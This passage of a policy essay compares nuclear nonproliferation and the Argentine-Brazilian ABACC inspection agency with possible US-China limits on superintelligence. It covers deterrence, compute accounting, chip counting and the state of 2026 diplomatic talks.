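The same question is open for superintelligence. If its builders could not control it, it would be worse than useless to them. Grace uses a simple game to show how much depends on this. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If there is a catastrophe, both lose ten units, and any builder still pays the cost. The table gives one player's average result:

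| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Rival holds back: build / hold back | Rival builds: build / hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 / 0 | −1 / −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 / 0 | −6 / −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 100% | −11 / 0 | −11 / −10 | Hold back |

With these numbers, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 45%. If a rival builds, building too stays worthwhile up to 90%, because holding back would no longer prevent the catastrophe. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of probabilities in which each side should hold back if, and only if, the other does.

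Grace says she made up the numbers, and real governments do not share one estimate of the risk. But the game shows that racing is not always the best choice when there is a rival. In the middle range, the players are in a similar position to Argentina and Brazil, each of which accepted limits because the other did.

Self-interest would be enough to produce this kind of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects rarer cases, in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harms that would not directly affect them. The five states fit that description badly, since they mostly weighed their own security, money and standing. If superintelligence endangers the country that builds it, their self-interest may make them the better precedent.

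### A disputed danger

A serious difficulty in applying these cases to AI is that governments don't share a belief in its danger comparable to their belief in nuclear danger. The world learned in August 1945 what an atomic bomb could do. In an essay for the Washington meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because it improves step by step while companies and armies put it to use. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks that a strong belief in nuclear danger led states to accept IAEA inspections that they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive.

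Hiroshima at first made governments want the bomb, however, and Swedish opinion turned against Sweden owning one only after years of campaigning.

Grace cites a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and Finke notes that leading figures from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the risk to that of nuclear war. But a statement signed by a few experts does not commit a government. If one government thinks the chance of catastrophe is tiny while the other thinks it is large, the first will see an ordinary arms race and have little reason to stop when the second does.

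### Months instead of decades

Sweden put off its decision for about ten years, and McNamara estimates that the nonproliferation framework took about 25 years to negotiate and put in place. AI rivals have much less time. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why waiting could remove the option of restraint. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. The computing power needed to reach a given ability would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years at the lower rate, or in about twenty months at the higher one. By then, a limit that covers only very large data centres would miss the projects it was meant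 to stop.

A decision to build is also harder to reverse with AI than with nuclear weapons. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and let inspectors count the uranium, but a state that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Barnett therefore argues that restraint has to come before training.

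Delay would also have a different effect on AI. Swedish ministers' refusal to decide ended the country's program because only the state would have paid for a plutonium plant. AI companies do not need a government's money or approval to continue, so a government that postpones its decision is in effect letting them build.

Barnett replies that governments can still act while doing so requires little of them. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Governments could start tracking these now without deciding whether to stop anything. Restraint also might not have to be permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war over AI, argues that adversaries may need to trust American restraint only until the strategic situation changes.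 Both replies show that quick action is possible, but the nuclear cases contain no example of it. South Africa came closest, dismantling its weapons within two years of de Klerk's decision, but its war was already ending.

### Restraint through threats and denial

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) draw a different lesson from nuclear history. They consider a voluntary halt implausible because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain states instead. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They also propose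 denying advanced chips to terrorists and small hostile states, as governments have done with fissile material.

The Cold War parallel is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual destruction deterred the superpowers from using nuclear weapons, but they kept building thousands of them. A threat to stop a rival from building is closer to a threat of preventive attack. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note, but it did not do so, and China got the bomb.

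Debs and Monteiro give the threat of attack a larger role, but there is little sign that such a threat was decisive in any of the five states. Withholding nuclear materials has a mixed record as well, since the American refusal to supply fuel pushed Argentina to enrich uranium in secret.

Deterrence and agreement can be combined. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to accept inspections so that nobody sabotages a harmless data centre by mistake. Their scheme still depends on each government judging quickly and correctly what the other is building, and a wrong guess could start a war.

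### The closest match

Argentina and Brazil resemble the United States and China more than the other cases do. The two countries in each pair have similar technology, and neither has yet built what the other most fears. Each can also watch its rival and hold back only if the rival does. Sweden and Switzerland could not do this with the Soviet Union, and South Africa had no nuclear rival to bargain with.

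Brazil agreed to inspections only after it had caught up with Argentina in enrichment. China may be just as unwilling to accept an AI freeze while it is behind, and the United States may not want one while it is ahead. The RAND study that Hatz summarises also warns, based on the Baruch Plan, that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

The rivalry between the United States and China is more dangerous than the one between Argentina and Brazil was. Argentina and Brazil had settled their main quarrel and stopped planning for war against each other before they let inspectors in. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and each has to consider a war over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips. Their relationship is closer in hostility to that of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, when the plan for international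 control of atomic energy failed.

The nuclear and AI rivals differ even more in their intentions. Neither Argentina nor Brazil is known to have decided to build a bomb, so inspections could confirm a choice both had in effect already made. Aguirre thinks the United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence on their own before an agreement could hold them to it. Neither has done so, and he points out that several leading AI companies were founded to build machines as capable as people.

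## What a two-country inspection agency for AI would need

If the United States and China each decided against building superintelligence, each would still want to check that the other was keeping to its decision. Argentina and Brazil have checked each other's nuclear programs through ABACC since the early 1990s. ABACC counts nuclear material, applies a shared rulebook and sends inspectors from each country to the other. A joint commission deals with discrepancies, special arrangements protect industrial secrets, and the IAEA makes its own measurements as a second check. An AI agency would need a counterpart to each of these.

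In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the strongest inspection system of each kind had no known major failures, although weaker early versions had missed secret facilities. He concluded that if governments prepared, the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to start early with an incomplete system that they could strengthen quickly once they had the political will.

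### Chips instead of uranium

Inspectors count uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without them. The closest equivalent for AI is the specialised chips that companies use by the thousand to train leading models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. An agency could therefore register new chips as they left the factory.

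Finding the chips already in use would be harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives this job to each country's police and intelligence agencies. They would work from sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from insiders. Owners would have to move their chips to monitored sites, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

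The drafters considered registering only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. They rejected the idea because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. ABACC also had to account for existing stocks, though on a smaller scale. According to Marzo and colleagues, its inspections rose in 1994 because it had to verify the two countries' first full declarations under the Quadripartite Agreement.

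Inspectors could run some checks remotely. A server at a known location can send a signal to a chip and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, because nothing travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this method as new to export control but possible with existing technology. The method is only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering.

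Counting chips doesn't reveal which models already exist, and anyone who has a model can copy it, which isn't true of uranium. The draft treaty therefore aims to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. If one already existed, the agency would also have to control inference, the running of trained models, which is most of what AI chips do for ordinary customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping such a model in a heavily guarded data centre and monitoring everything that runs there, but nobody could confirm that the model hadn't been copied elsewhere before it was guarded.

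### A 2% gap in a large data centre

The agency would also have to establish what the chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors check it. The aim is to show that too little unexplained computing time remains for a forbidden training run.

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

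100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If 2% of this total is unaccounted for in the register, the gap is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Data centre's work in 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained 2% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ |
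| Draft treaty's ban | 10²⁴ |
| Draft treaty's threshold for monitoring | 10²² |

The unexplained work is six times the limit and more than enough to train DeepSeek-R1. In the earlier example of a small enrichment plant, inspectors could reliably detect the loss of 2.3 kg of U-235, about a thirtieth of a significant quantity. Relative to the amount each system is meant to detect, the AI accounts are about 200 times less precise.

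Better measurement would help, but not enough. With the 0.2% accuracy that the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant, the smallest discrepancy that inspectors of this data centre could reliably notice would be about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still twice the limit. This is because the site is so large. In three months it does about 310 times the work of a forbidden training run, while the enrichment plant handled fewer than five significant quantities in a year.

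A higher limit would make the accounting much easier. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold in 2024 for extra government scrutiny, and a 2% gap would be only a sixteenth of that. The drafters chose a lower limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Governments would therefore have to choose between a limit they could verify well and one that left a wide margin of safety.

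Inspectors could also make unexplained computing time less useful for training. Training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access. At the speed assumed here, one group would have to run continuously for about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. ABACC's seals do a similar job, since inspectors don't have to remeasure material under an intact seal.

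Counting the chips themselves is much simpler. About 320 of the 100,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in 90 days. If that many were missing or replaced by dummies, inspectors who checked 940 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the 16-chip rule. Sixteen unmonitored chips would pass the lower threshold in 18 days. They would need about five years to reach the banned level, so the rule still supports the ban well.

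The draft treaty's limit is also stricter than some verification researchers assume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips would exceed the treaty's limit in about two weeks.

### A rulebook that would need constant revision

ABACC's basic rules are fixed by treaty, but its commission can update the procedures. This division would suit AI, though far more would have to go into the procedures. Marzo and colleagues mention one major revision of the common rules, soon after 1990, when Argentina and Brazil decided to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since then.

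The amount of computing needed to build a dangerous model would keep falling as algorithms improved. The draft treaty assumes a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years to remain equally strict. Progress can also come suddenly. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

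The proposal would restrict research as well as training. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only methods on an approved list, since a new method would suggest forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

ABACC has no equivalent of checks on AI research. It accounts for nuclear material, and the Swedish and Swiss cases show that much weapons work can be done on paper, which a count of material would not reveal. Restricting research would also be more intrusive than anything Argentina and Brazil accepted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse its verification methods, and that publishing them could help people who want to break the rules.

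Another difficulty is that the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. So can uranium, but reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which takes time and a suitable plant. A chip running a model for customers could be training a new one a few minutes later. ABACC inspects a plant more often if someone could quickly turn its material into a weapon. By that standard, AI chips would need constant monitoring.

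Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to examine another problem, the growth of computing power during a pause. The more computing power a country has, the sooner a secret project could catch up with the most advanced AI models from before the pause, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In one example, both countries have reason to cooperate for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the mathematical model's assumptions, but it is plausible that more computing power would leave less time to respond.

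Limiting the number of chips would slow a country that broke the agreement. If existing chips and the factories that supply them were shut down, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. This option was considered for the treaty, which instead lets chips remain in use so that people can keep the benefits of current AI.

### Inspectors from a competitor

ABACC borrows its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries because they know the technology. An AI agency that did the same would send engineers from Chinese AI companies into American data centres, and American engineers into Chinese ones. They would be good at spotting irregularities, but their employers would gain a great deal from what they saw. An Argentine who learned how a Brazilian centrifuge worked would still have to build one, whereas someone who copied a model would have the finished product. An AI agency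 would probably need career inspectors who had no job at an AI company to go back to.

Inspection requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras to ensure that declared chips stay in place. The draft treaty would give inspectors continuous access to the chips until engineers develop reliable devices to do more of the monitoring.

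Private ownership would make it harder to arrange access for inspectors. State bodies run most of the important nuclear plants in Argentina and Brazil, so the governments that signed the agreement could order them to admit inspectors. American data centres mostly belong to companies with shareholders, customers and lawyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not analyse such obstacles but warns that they may matter sooner than the technical limits do.

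The survey also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, as Argentina and Brazil do through ABACC. Marzo and colleagues stress that ABACC does not replace the two national nuclear authorities. Each country has to maintain its own strong system of control, and ABACC verifies the result. An AI agency would likewise need an American and a Chinese regulator that already knew where the chips were and had the legal power to inspect them.

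The American company Anthropic offers a small example of resident inspection. In October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

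Even narrow redactions can remove the most important evidence. In November METR published an assessment, based on internal data, of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff had at least seen the evidence, so readers could rely on their judgement. This arrangement would be much harder with Chinese inspectors, because an American company would want to keep such information from Chinese developers too. Anthropic also invited METR in, whereas an inspection agency has to work even when the host doesn't want inspectors.

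### Checking the work without seeing it

Brazil hides its centrifuges behind panels but lets inspectors measure what goes through the pipes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another example from nuclear arms control, in which two Soviet missiles, one banned and one permitted, looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, without dismantling them.

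AI researchers want similar methods for data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. Three rely on hardware and three on people:

| Method | What inspectors would learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A protected record of what each chip did | Basic versions are common; versions that could withstand a hostile state still need research |
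| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs designing and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors, with samples of the work run again | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | What insiders know | Ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
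| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a company's or country's account | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Signs of secret sites or projects | In use, but hard to share with others as proof |

The second and third methods most resemble the arrangement with the pipes in Brazil. Inspectors would take a sample of a data centre's declared work, run it again on other chips and compare the results. ABACC can send a uranium sample from Brazil to an Argentine laboratory, but a sample of AI work might contain the model itself. Both sides would therefore need a computing site that neither could secretly control, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

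They expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research. The main exception is a secure processor that sits beside a chip and checks its activity. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. That estimate dates from November 2024. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable devices among the unsolved tasks, so the two years should probably be counted from when somebody funds the work properly. They suggest pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment before any government relies on it.

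Even perfect devices would verify only that a country had followed the rules. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that no comparable test shows whether an AI system will cause harm. They are right about AI systems, but chips and electricity are as measurable as uranium. An agency could therefore confirm that a training run had stayed below 10²⁴ operations, but not that the resulting model was safe. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction and leave the choice of effective rules to other research.

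### Who decides what a discrepancy means

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, partly so that neither country would have to accuse the other when their figures didn't match. An AI agency would need this buffer even more, because a 2% gap could come from a faulty meter or a forbidden model. The draft treaty puts a technical body under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. As in ABACC's commission, each country could delay a finding against itself.

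Speed would matter more than it does for ABACC. A site with 10,000 chips could pass the draft's limit in about three days, so an agency that spent months looking for an innocent explanation might finish too late. It could ask the operator to stop the suspect chips while it investigated. Companies would resist, since an idle data centre loses money and a rival could use false alarms to cause delays. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

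A rule from nuclear inspections would also help. The two countries can agree in advance that refusing to cooperate is itself a violation, so that inspectors don't have to prove what a country is hiding.

The response to a proven violation is less clear. *How to Catch a GPU* stops at detection and does not say which responses would deter cheating. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to disrupt a dangerous project. ABACC has no such powers, and two countries that did not greatly fear each other could do without them.

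### A second opinion

The IAEA, whose checks help outsiders trust ABACC, was more than thirty years old when ABACC began work. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between governments' AI safety institutes. Countries that wanted advanced chips would have to accept its oversight.

That incentive would work better on countries that import chips than on the United States, whose companies design most of them. China would also have reason to distrust an agency that grew out of a network of institutes in the United States and allied countries, the starting point Belfield proposes. An outside agency acceptable to both would probably need staff and money from countries aligned with neither.

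Other countries would also have to take part. The treaty's drafters estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. ABACC did not have this problem because its purpose was to verify that Argentina and Brazil were not building nuclear weapons, which did not depend on what other countries did.

Outside help would be most valuable for finding secret sites, which is ABACC's weakest area. *How to Catch a GPU* argues, from a single analysis, that outsiders can detect a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That is about thirty times as many chips as needed to exceed the draft's limit in 90 days. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but the survey does not establish how small. National intelligence agencies would have to tell inspectors about sites that would otherwise be missed, as they told the IAEA about South Africa's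 test site.

### The conditions that ABACC had

People who have worked for ABACC say the politics behind it mattered at least as much as the technical design. Marzo and colleagues begin with political will and list seven joint presidential statements on nuclear policy between 1985 and 1990. The treaty that followed became law in both countries after their congresses approved it.

In *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), Goldemberg, Feu Alvim (a former secretary of ABACC) and Mafra emphasise the two countries' lack of a motive for nuclear weapons. They write that neither country had global ambitions or faced a regional threat, and that Brazilians had concluded nuclear weapons would make their country a target and do little to defend it. They think inspections then reduced the motive further by building trust.

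Researchers outside the agency add other conditions. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* describes how trust grew as scientists designed the inspections and officials turned their ideas into agreements. *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, attributes ABACC's survival to insulation from the foreign ministries, technical staff who stayed for many years, equal inspections and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. The paper overstates this insulation, since each foreign ministry has had a seat on ABACC's commission. CEBRI warns that these conditions do not automatically exist in other fields, even between the same two countries.

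### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China began to talk about AI more regularly in 2026. After President Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping went to Washington in September for a two-day summit. It ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a line to discuss AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

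The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the dialogue's name is less significant than it sounds. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from this term. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. Neither statement mentions limits or inspections.

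Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump also said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December). The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

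Measured against the conditions behind ABACC, this is an early stage:

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil in 1991 | United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment by leaders | Seven joint statements, with a promise of peaceful use | Agreement to talk, with no promise to limit AI |
| Little to fear from each other | War plans abandoned, main quarrel settled | Nuclear-armed rivals with a possible war over Taiwan |
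| No global ambitions | Neither had any | Both have them |
| Comparable technology | Both had small enrichment plants | Both train advanced models, but the United States leads and restricts chip sales |
| Specialists who work together | Official contacts since 1980, a joint group since 1985 | A new dialogue and a planned incident channel |
| Legal basis | A treaty that both congresses approved | None |

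The closest South American parallel is the 1980 nuclear cooperation agreement between Argentina and Brazil, which did not limit either country's program. The two countries took another eleven years to create ABACC, their joint inspection agency. The United States and China could move faster if an accident frightened them both, but they have not yet agreed on what an AI agency would check.

### Can enemies inspect each other?

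ABACC's conditions may be stricter than necessary. Finke considers START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. The two superpowers were not friends, yet each let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. They had already tried inspections on shorter-range missiles, where less was at stake. Some people at ABACC have also thought its model could work between hostile states. In *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World* (Valente 2010), ABACC's Argentine secretary, Antonio Oliveira, suggested it for the Middle East, the two Koreas, and India and Pakistan.

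START therefore shows that countries can accept inspections without trusting each other. But it worked under easier conditions than an AI agreement would. Each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so it could still have retaliated if inspectors had missed a few hidden missiles. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, one successful secret project could be enough to gain it, so the 2% gap in the data centre would matter far more than a few missing missiles.

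The successors to START also show how such agreements can break down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, and accused the United States of violations. The treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries had a joint commission to discuss compliance disputes, but they inspected each other directly rather than through a separate agency. ABACC has lasted longer, though its members have had much less to disagree about.

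### Where the two countries could start

Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system fits both histories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests practising on chip exports, where location checks would be useful immediately and could later support a wider agreement. But these checks would be one-sided, because the United States would be monitoring chips that other countries had bought. China already objects to the export controls and would have little reason to see their enforcement as a first step toward mutual inspection.

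The superintelligence treaty proposal starts with transparency and confidence building, and adds limits in stages. Each country could begin by letting the other's inspectors count the chips in a single data centre, a modest equivalent of the presidential visits to Pilcaniyeu and Iperó. This would need no new technology and would expose little about the models inside. It would verify almost nothing about the rest of either country's chips but, like the presidents' visits, it would make it harder for officials to insist that foreigners must never come in.
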